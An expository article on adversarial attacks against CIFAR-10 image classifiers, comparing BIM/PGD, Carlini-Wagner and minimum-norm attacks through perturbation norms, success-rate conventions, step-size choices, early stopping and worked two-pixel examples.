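# BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10: success rates, perturbation size and the effect of stopping at the first misclassification

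## CIFAR-10 classifiers, perturbation size and two kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In images, the change, or perturbation, can be too small for a person to see. The basic iterative method (BIM), the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool are three algorithms for finding such changes. Each alters an image repeatedly, using the classifier's gradients to choose each step. BIM tries to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a set limit on the size of the perturbation. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This difference makes the three methods' success rates and perturbation sizes hard to compare, even when they come from the same network and the same images.

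### Images, logits and gradients

CIFAR-10 is a set of small labelled photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together at the University of Toronto in 2009. Its original purpose, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, was to evaluate generative models; it became a widely used benchmark for image classification later. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each image as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as a byte from 0 to 255. Papers on attacks usually divide by 255, so pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest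 change that a stored image can hold is 1/255, about 0.004.

A neural network turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. This loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

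Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This input gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the classifier errs when this margin is negative. A successful attack moves the image across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal.

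Computing the input gradient requires white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the network and its parameters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming this access when testing any defence, since a defender cannot count on the method staying secret. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label. The smallest change that makes a classifier label a frog as a truck is at least as large as the smallest change that makes it give any wrong label, so targeted and untargeted distances should be reported separately. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image.

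### Measuring the change

Papers on these attacks often measure perturbation size with one of two distances. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 3,072 values. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Carlini and Wagner use both and acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

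If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by ε, the L2 distance from the original is the square root of 3,072 ε², or 55.4 ε. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore allows an L2 distance of up to about 1.74. Changing 100 values by 8/255 and leaving the rest alone gives an L2 distance of 0.31. An L2 distance of 0.5 can come from changing one value by 0.5, which is plainly visible as a speck, or from changing every value by 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. For any CIFAR-10 perturbation, the L2 distance is between one and 55.4 times the L-infinity distance.

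The usual perturbation limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, take both from standard benchmark practice. A perturbation can satisfy either limit and break the other. A single bright speck can satisfy the L2 limit but break the L-infinity one, while shifting every value by 8/255 does the reverse. A network's score under one limit is therefore weak evidence about its score under the other.

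### Two optimisation problems

Write x for the image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation, J for the cross-entropy and ε for the budget, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use. A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to predicted label of (x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

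The double bars stand for the distance the attacker has chosen, and the last condition in each line keeps the result a valid image. For a targeted attack, the label condition becomes "equal to the target".

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain why the second problem is harder. In the first, both conditions concern δ itself, so an algorithm can take a gradient step and then clip or shrink δ back to the permitted size. In the second, one condition concerns the network's output, and no simple projection can restore it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already posed the problem in this form and described a workaround that Carlini and Wagner later refined. The workaround replaces the condition on the output with a penalty for correct classification, adds that penalty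 to the quantity being minimised, and searches for the right weight between the two terms. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the answer is approximate.

Fixed-budget attacks such as BIM and minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool also leave the image at different distances past the decision boundary. The fixed-budget objective doesn't reward stopping at the boundary, so the attack keeps raising the loss and tends to finish near the edge of its budget, well inside a wrong class. A good minimum-norm attack finishes barely over the boundary. Comparing the average perturbations of BIM and DeepFool therefore largely means comparing a budget the experimenter chose with a measured result.

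An image can have a high loss and still be classified correctly. With ten classes, a true-class probability above one half (a loss below 0.69) guarantees the correct label, and a probability below one tenth (a loss above 2.30) guarantees a wrong one. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack on which BIM is based. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation at x and solved the fixed-budget problem for that approximation: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the input gradient. For a linear two-class model, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget increases the loss more.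 On CIFAR-10, the method drove one network to an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but preprocessing had given the images a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this is not 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and his co-authors took such results as a sign that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later provided evidence against this, measuring significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. If the slope changes that much along the way, it makes sense to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each, as BIM does. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add that FGSM was never meant as a strong attack and should not be the only one in an evaluation.

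### Success rate, robust accuracy and the robustness curve

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images for which it finds a misclassified version. This rate means very little without a limit on how much the attack may change each image. An attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which leaves the classifier to guess. An attack with no limit on distance should therefore reach 100%, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign that someone has applied it incorrectly. For such attacks, they ask for the mean or median distance instead, or for a stated distance beyond which an example counts as a failure. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool both have no distance limit, so a table that gives DeepFool 100% and BIM 90% at 8/255 would not show that DeepFool is the stronger attack.

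Papers also differ over which images to count. The success rates in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) cover only images that the model already labelled correctly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) averages over the whole test set, where an image that the model already gets wrong needs a perturbation of size zero. If a network is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an attack causes it to misclassify 450 of those, the success rate is 50% by the first convention and 55% by the second. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack at a given budget, is 45% in either case. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the first kind of success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy.

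Any error in these figures overstates the classifier's robustness. If an attack returns a misclassified image at a distance of 0.3, the true minimum distance is at most 0.3 but might be 0.1. If the attack finds nothing within the budget, an adversarial example may still exist there. The measured minimum distance and robust accuracy are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. A lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

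The gap between the upper bound an attack gives and the true minimum distance has been measured for at least one very small network. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. They then used a formal verifier to search for the true minimum. In L-infinity, the verifier finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038, with an average reduction of about 12% per case. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the distance the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. CIFAR-10 networks are far too large for that verifier. As a substitute,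 Cinà and colleagues use the smallest distance that any of about a hundred attack implementations finds for each image, which is still an upper bound but a tighter one.

The distances for individual images give more information than a single success rate. Let d(x) be the smallest distance that an attack finds for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve. Suppose five images have L2 distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at a budget of 0.3, 20% at 0.5 and zero from 0.7 onwards. A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image, because the sorted distances give the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every budget or a binary search over budgets for each image.

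The median distance is the perturbation size at which the robust accuracy curve falls to one half. A score at a single budget, such as those the RobustBench leaderboard reports using the AutoAttack bundle of attacks, is only one point on the curve and can mislead. In CIFAR-10 tests by Scionis and colleagues, one network had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and another had 58.9%, but the second network had the higher robust accuracy at larger budgets.

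### A classifier with two pixels

On a linear classifier it is possible to work out both problems by hand. Take an "image" of two values, x = (x₁, x₂), and the score

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5.

The logits are f for class A and 0 for class B, so f is the logit margin for A. The label is A when f is positive and B when f is negative. The starting image is x = (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.73 there, and the cross-entropy is 0.31. The gradient of f is (3, 4) everywhere. The gradient of the loss points the opposite way, so following it lowers both coordinates of x.

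*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the distance to any linear boundary as the absolute value of f divided by a norm of the weights, where the norm depends on how distance is measured. For L2, the norm is the Euclidean length of (3, 4), which is 5, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The shortest path to it is parallel to the weight vector and ends at (0.38, 0.34). The second value changes more than the first because its weight is larger.

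For L-infinity, the right norm of the weights is the sum of their absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. Lowering both values by ε is a perturbation of L-infinity size ε and lowers f by 7ε, so the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143, away, at (0.357, 0.357). This is not the nearest point under L2. The L2 solution has an L-infinity size of 0.16, larger than 1/7, and the L-infinity solution has an L2 length of 0.202, slightly more than the L2 solution's 0.2.

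An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is too small for any attack to succeed here. The lowest f within that budget is 0.3, at (0.4, 0.4), so the label stays A. With a budget of 0.2, a fixed-budget attack crosses the boundary and uses the whole budget, ending at (0.3, 0.3), where f = −0.4. A minimum-norm attack on the same image should return a distance just over 1/7, because at exactly 1/7 f is 0 and the two classes are tied.

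## The basic iterative method: spending a fixed budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM, a repeated FGSM with small steps, while testing whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

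Here α is the step size. The clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. If the original value is v and the step would change it to v′, the clipped result is min{1, v + ε, max{0, v − ε, v′}}. With ε = 0.03, an original value of 0.98 can fall to 0.95 but can rise only to 1.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and his co-authors wanted this version for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack there may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They considered the untargeted version sufficient for CIFAR-10, whose classes are few and distinct.

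### Sign steps, step size and the random start

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so a pixel value moves by α whether its entry is tiny or large. As in FGSM, no other step of the same L-infinity size raises the linearised loss more. Using the sign also makes α easier to choose, because step length no longer depends on how steep the loss is for a given network or image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues give this reason for using sign steps in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For an L2 budget, Dong, Fu and colleagues instead divide the gradient by its Euclidean length in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020).

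The gradient's sign for a given pixel value can change between steps, which moves the value back. The final BIM perturbation can therefore contain +ε, −ε and values in between, whereas FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε.

Kurakin and his co-authors set α to 1/255, a single brightness level. With ε also counted in brightness levels, they ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let the attack reach the edge of its budget without too much computation. Later CIFAR-10 experiments mostly let the attack move farther relative to its budget. The table includes settings from *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). Its last column gives the farthest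 one pixel value could move, with every step in the same direction and no clipping, divided by the budget. If this ratio is below 1, the attack cannot reach the edge of its budget.

| Experiment | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps | Steps × α ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, rule applied to a budget of 8/255 | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
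| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| Dong and colleagues | varies | 0.15ε | 20 | 3 |
| Steinberg and Munro | 3/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Doldo and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | up to 1,000 | up to 250 |

Mądry and his co-authors call their attack projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is the same as BIM's, since clipping is the projection onto an L-infinity budget, but PGD starts from an image drawn uniformly at random from those within the budget. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) and *Torchattacks* (2020), which describe two collections of attack code, both list the random start as an option, so an attack labelled PGD is BIM when that option is off.

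A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result, in case one run gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. How much this helps depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with 100,000 random starts for each. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) nevertheless recommends restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness. Doldo and colleagues found that restarts lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on three such CIFAR-10 networks.

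### What happens after the label flips

In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and the image starts at (0.5, 0.5). The budget is ε = 0.2 and the step size is α = 0.05. Both entries of the loss gradient are negative everywhere, so each step lowers both pixel values by 0.05 and lowers f by 7 × 0.05 = 0.35.

| Step | Image | f | Label | Loss | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
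|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | A | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.65 | A | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.30 | A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | −0.05 | B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.212 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.30) | −0.40 | B | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.283 |

The label flips at step 3, but the loss can still rise, so BIM takes step 4 and uses up the budget. A fifth step would move the image to (0.25, 0.25), and clipping would return it to (0.30, 0.30).

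The same thing happens in a network with ten classes because the cross-entropy has no special value at the decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient in terms of the logits z and the class probabilities p:

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i, summing over the wrong classes i.

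The factor 1 − p_y, which scales the gradient term that lowers the true class's logit, grows as the true class loses probability, so it is larger after the misclassification than before. Even if the factor shrank, the sign function would keep the steps at full size.

Steinberg and Munro found a pattern consistent with BIM finishing well inside the wrong class. They attacked the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that their network had classified correctly, then projected the activations of its second-to-last layer to two dimensions. For 99.5% of BIM examples but only 35% of Carlini-Wagner examples, the nearest unmodified image in the best-scoring projection belonged to the class the network now predicted. Airplanes altered by Carlini-Wagner mostly lay just outside the airplane cluster. The exact gap means little, because a two-dimensional projection distorts distances and Steinberg and Munro suspect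 that their score suits Carlini-Wagner poorly.

Doldo and colleagues report that the PGD implementations in the widely used libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and ART run every step without checking whether the attack has succeeded. Their own version stops as soon as the label changes. On the three CIFAR-10 networks they attacked, all trained for robustness, the median successful attack needed three steps. Starting from the original image, three steps of 2/255 can change each pixel value by at most 6/255, whereas a full run would normally use the whole 8/255 budget. *PGD-Imp* (2024) uses a similar check, but only in the later iterations, to make the changes harder to see.

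Stopping early can't reduce the success rate, and it can raise it slightly compared with checking only the final image, because an image that crosses the boundary may later cross back. It can also change the reported distance a great deal. In the two-pixel example, the same attack on the same image gives an L2 distance of 0.212 with early stopping and 0.283 without it. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last image they produce, which isn't necessarily the best. Their benchmark avoids this problem by recording every query to the network and keeping the closest misclassified image.

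With a random start, early stopping can overstate the perturbation an image needs. If the start changes each of the image's 3,072 pixel values by a uniform random amount between −ε and ε, it is already about 32ε from the original in L2, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. For ε = 8/255, that distance is about 1.0 before the first step. If an L2 change of 0.1 would have been enough to cause a misclassification, the image may then appear to need a change ten times as large.

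### Searching for the smallest budget

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the minimum distance. The experimenter runs BIM at several values of ε and keeps the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. A binary search does this efficiently by trying the midpoint of an interval, then keeping the lower half after a success and the upper half after a failure.

On the two-pixel classifier, a binary search tests budgets between 0 and 0.2, with α fixed at 0.05. BIM fails at 0.1, succeeds at 0.15, fails at 0.125 and 0.1375, and succeeds at 0.14375. The true minimum is 1/7, or about 0.1429, so five runs bring the estimate within 1% of it. Stopping a single run at the first success gave 0.15, an error of 5%, because the result could only be a multiple of the step size.

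Carlini and Wagner used such a search to compare BIM with their own L-infinity attack, with α fixed at 1/256. Dong and colleagues make α depend on the budget and run 20 steps at each value of ε, so ten rounds of search would need 200 gradients per image. *Foolbox* (2017) describes software that automates the search, with attacks that tune their own settings to return the smallest perturbation they can find. A published BIM distance may therefore be either the smallest perturbation found by a search or the chosen budget.

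Binary search assumes that if BIM succeeds at one budget, it also succeeds at every larger one. But BIM may take a different path at a larger budget and miss the adversarial example it found at the smaller one, even though that example is still within the budget. The search then moves to larger budgets, and its final estimate is too high. The estimate applies only to the distance that the attack limits, so estimating the smallest L2 perturbation requires the L2 version of BIM.

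### Too few steps and badly sized steps

BIM can fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget, and Kurakin et al. state that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. The simplest cause of failure is taking too few steps. On the two-pixel classifier, two steps of 0.05 leave f at 0.30 and the label at A, although a budget of 0.2 is more than enough to change the label.

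An attack may need more steps than it takes to reach the edge of the budget. One of the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept an accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps of 2/255 and 45.8% against 20, with a budget of 8/255 both times. Seven steps add up to 14/255, which is more than enough to reach the limit, so the later steps help by finding better combinations of pixel values within the budget.

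More steps don't help if the step size is wrong. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value has risen by 0.12, and α is 0.05. The change goes from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15, then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15 without reaching 0.12. Doldo and colleagues observed such cycles in real networks, at the edge of the budget. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack began to alternate between two images after 845 steps. Once BIM returns to an earlier image, it gets the same gradients and repeats the same moves forever. With a smaller α, BIM would settle closer to the peak but might spend the whole run climbing toward a lower one.

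Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, draw the step size at random, and report better results than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at no extra cost. Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein, adjusts it according to progress. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the entire permitted range. Each update also includes some momentum: it adds 75% of the newly proposed move to 25% of the previous one. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

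- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and refines later. The user chooses only the number of steps.

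The gain over a well-chosen fixed step is modest on average. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using the cross-entropy loss. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best single PGD setting, which used momentum and α = ε/4. The larger benefit is not having to guess the step size, since the best fixed value varied from network to network.

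Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. They found fixed-step PGD stronger than APGD on two of three CIFAR-10 networks, by 7 and 11 percentage points. The 7-point gap probably comes from how they ran APGD. They measured a robust accuracy of 69.35% under APGD there, whereas Croce and Hein had obtained 61.74% at the same budget from a shorter run without restarts. Doldo and colleagues' fixed-step result was 62.02%, so the two methods look about equally strong on that network.

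### Vanishing gradients

A better step size doesn't help when the gradient is zero. If a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities in the gradient formula are close to 0. With a logit margin of 100, each wrong class has a probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds values not far below that to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so BIM leaves the pixel unchanged, which makes the classifier look robust even if it isn't.

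Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent success of defensive distillation to this effect. The defence trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. In their test on a digit classifier, it raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax leaves every prediction unchanged and should restore the gradients. This made one older attack work, but FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why.

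Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Most of its gradient entries were exactly zero, and APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67% at a budget of 0.031. They proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which is the negative of the logit margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so a confident network gains no protection from the scale of its logits. With this loss and five restarts, APGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.50%.

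## The Carlini-Wagner attack: trading distance against misclassification

Croce and Hein avoided vanishing gradients by working with logits instead of probabilities. Carlini and Wagner had done the same in 2016, but for the minimum-norm problem. They built separate versions of their attack for L2, L-infinity and the number of changed pixels. The L2 version is the best known.

### From a constraint to a penalty

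In the targeted minimum-norm problem, the network must predict a chosen wrong label t. Gradient descent can't use this condition directly. The label stays the same under almost every small change to the image and then switches all at once, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a loss g that is zero or negative exactly when the network predicts t. They add this loss to the squared L2 distance, with a weight c greater than 0:

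minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The earlier penalty method from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* used the cross-entropy as the loss and put the weight on the distance. Carlini and Wagner settled on a loss made from the logits z:

g(x′) = max(largest zᵢ(x′) over i ≠ t, minus z_t(x′); −κ).

When another class has the highest logit, g is the difference between that logit and the target's. For an untargeted attack, Rony and colleagues define g as the true class's logit margin, again with a floor at −κ.

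The confidence parameter κ (kappa) is the logit margin by which the network must misclassify the example. The misclassification term in the loss stops falling at the decision boundary when κ = 0, and when the wrong class leads by 1 if κ = 1. Beyond that point, only the distance term matters. On the two-pixel classifier, where f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and the image starts at (0.5, 0.5) with f = 1, raising κ from 0 to 1 increases the required L2 distance from 0.2 to 0.4, because f must fall to −1 instead of 0. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main comparisons and raised it only to test whether other networks would also misclassify the examples.

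### Keeping pixel values valid

Every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 1. BIM clips the image after each step, but this can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipped image is not the one the optimiser computed. If the clipping happens inside the loss function instead, the network still receives 1 when the optimiser pushes a value to 1.3, so the loss has no slope there to bring the value back.

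Carlini and Wagner chose a change of variables. They write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel values always lie between 0 and 1. A pixel value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) per unit of w. This is 0.5 for a mid-grey value and about 0.02 at v = 0.99, so nearly black and nearly white pixels respond slowly. At exactly 0 or 1, w would be infinite. In the code for the attack, *l2_attack.py* (2016), Carlini avoids this by shrinking the image's range very slightly before converting it.

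The attack's strength does not come from the change of variables, since clipping after each step works about as well. With the logit loss and randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the mean L2 distance was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

Carlini and Wagner run the descent with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set that variable's step size. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions but took much longer.

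### Choosing c

The two-pixel classifier shows how c controls the result. The cheapest way to lower f is to move against the weight vector (3, 4). After moving a distance s, the image has f = 1 − 5s, so with κ = 0 the quantity to minimise is

s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0).

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the penalty for correct classification is too weak to move the image to the boundary, so the image stops at a distance of 0.1, where f is still 0.5 and the label is still A. With c = 0.08, the slope reaches zero at s = 0.2, exactly on the boundary. For any larger c, 2.5c lies beyond the boundary, where f is 0 and only s² remains, so the minimum stays at 0.2.

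For a linear classifier, this threshold for c is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the gradient of f, so it varies between images and networks. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST image and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger values, which the formula predicts if their boundaries are farther away or their logits change more slowly.

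Exact minimisation gives the same answer for every c above 0.08, but a very large c can cause trouble when the minimisation proceeds in steps. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent on δ moves the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.1) in a single step, which puts it 0.5 from the original and far beyond the boundary. On this classifier, the distance term can pull the image straight back. In a neural network, the direction of that first step depends only on the slope at the original image, and the way back may lead to a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest.

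Carlini and Wagner saw both kinds of failure on MNIST when they varied c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their tests, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

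A binary search finds that value. Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by 10 until an attack succeeds, then tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Each round starts again from the original image. On the two-pixel classifier, the default nine rounds would be: 0.001 and 0.01 fail, 0.1 succeeds, 0.055 and 0.0775 fail, 0.0888, 0.0831 and 0.0803 succeed, and 0.0789 fails. The search approaches the threshold of 0.08, although every successful round gives a distance of about 0.2. On a real network, the successful rounds can end at different distances, and the later ones are often better.

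### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g before choosing one. The table gives their results for 1,000 MNIST images with random target labels and the tanh change of variables. They report figures only for MNIST but say the versions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. Here p_t is the target's probability, and "rival" means the highest-scoring class other than the target.

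| Loss | Success rate | Mean L2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Rival's lead in probability, with a floor at 0 | 44% | 3.22 |
| Rival's lead in probability, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of p_t below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of p_t | 100% | 3.58 |
| Rival's lead in logits, with a floor at 0 | 100% | 3.47 |
| Rival's lead in logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

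The mean of 3.22 covers only the 44% of images on which that loss worked, probably the easier ones, so it is not the best result. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses. It produced the largest perturbations among the losses that always succeeded, but the three losses with success rates of 44% to 55% could reasonably be called the worst too.

Their explanation is that c stays fixed throughout a descent, so the loss needs a similar slope at the original image and at the boundary. Logits roughly meet this condition. Along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

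Probabilities, by contrast, can change far faster near the decision boundary than near the original image. With two classes and a target logit 14 below its rival's, the target's probability is about one in a million. It rises by p(1 − p) per unit of logit, which is also about one in a million at the start but 0.25 at the boundary. A c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the boundary, and the distance term has little effect on the descent toward misclassification. For the cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For the loss based on the shortfall of p_t, the search found an average c of a million.

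This explanation fits the true class's cross-entropy, the loss BIM uses, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident and right. The gradient of the target's cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start. The paper's notation leaves unclear which loss Carlini and Wagner used. The formula refers to the target, but its minus sign makes sense only for the true class. The formula for the logarithm loss, −log(2p_t − 2), must also contain a misprint, because it is undefined for every probability. If they meant −log(2p_t), that loss is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, and the mean distance it gave was only about 3% above the best. The comparison is probably evidence against using the true class's cross-entropy in a penalty, but provides little evidence against using the target's.

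Carlini (2016) tells users of the attack code in *nn robust attacks* to supply the network without its softmax, so that the attack uses logits rather than probabilities. If a user leaves the softmax in, the attack minimises the rival's lead in probability, the loss that failed on 56% of the images in the table.

### Continuing after the first success

The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps running after the label changes. After every step, Carlini's code checks whether the current image counts as a success and is closer to the original than the best success so far. If so, the code saves the image. Either way, the descent continues to the end of the round, and the search then moves on to another value of c. The attack returns the closest successful image from any step of any round.

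In the run with c = 10, continuing after the first success reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.2014, less than 1% above the true minimum of 0.2. After the first step, the two-pixel image is at (0.2, 0.1), with f = −1.5 and the label B. The loss is now at its floor, so only the squared distance has a gradient, and each step shrinks the perturbation by 2%. After 45 more steps, the image is 0.2014 from the original and still has the label B. The next step returns it to class A, so 0.2014 is the distance saved.

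Because the attack saves the best image, the last one also need not be adversarial. Near the boundary, the distance term pulls the image into the correct class and the loss term pushes it out again, so the final step can land on either side. The search therefore treats a value of c as successful if any step in its round succeeded.

The code has an optional early exit that depends on progress rather than on the label. With the default settings, it ends the round if the total of the two terms has not fallen by at least 0.01% from its value 1,000 steps earlier.

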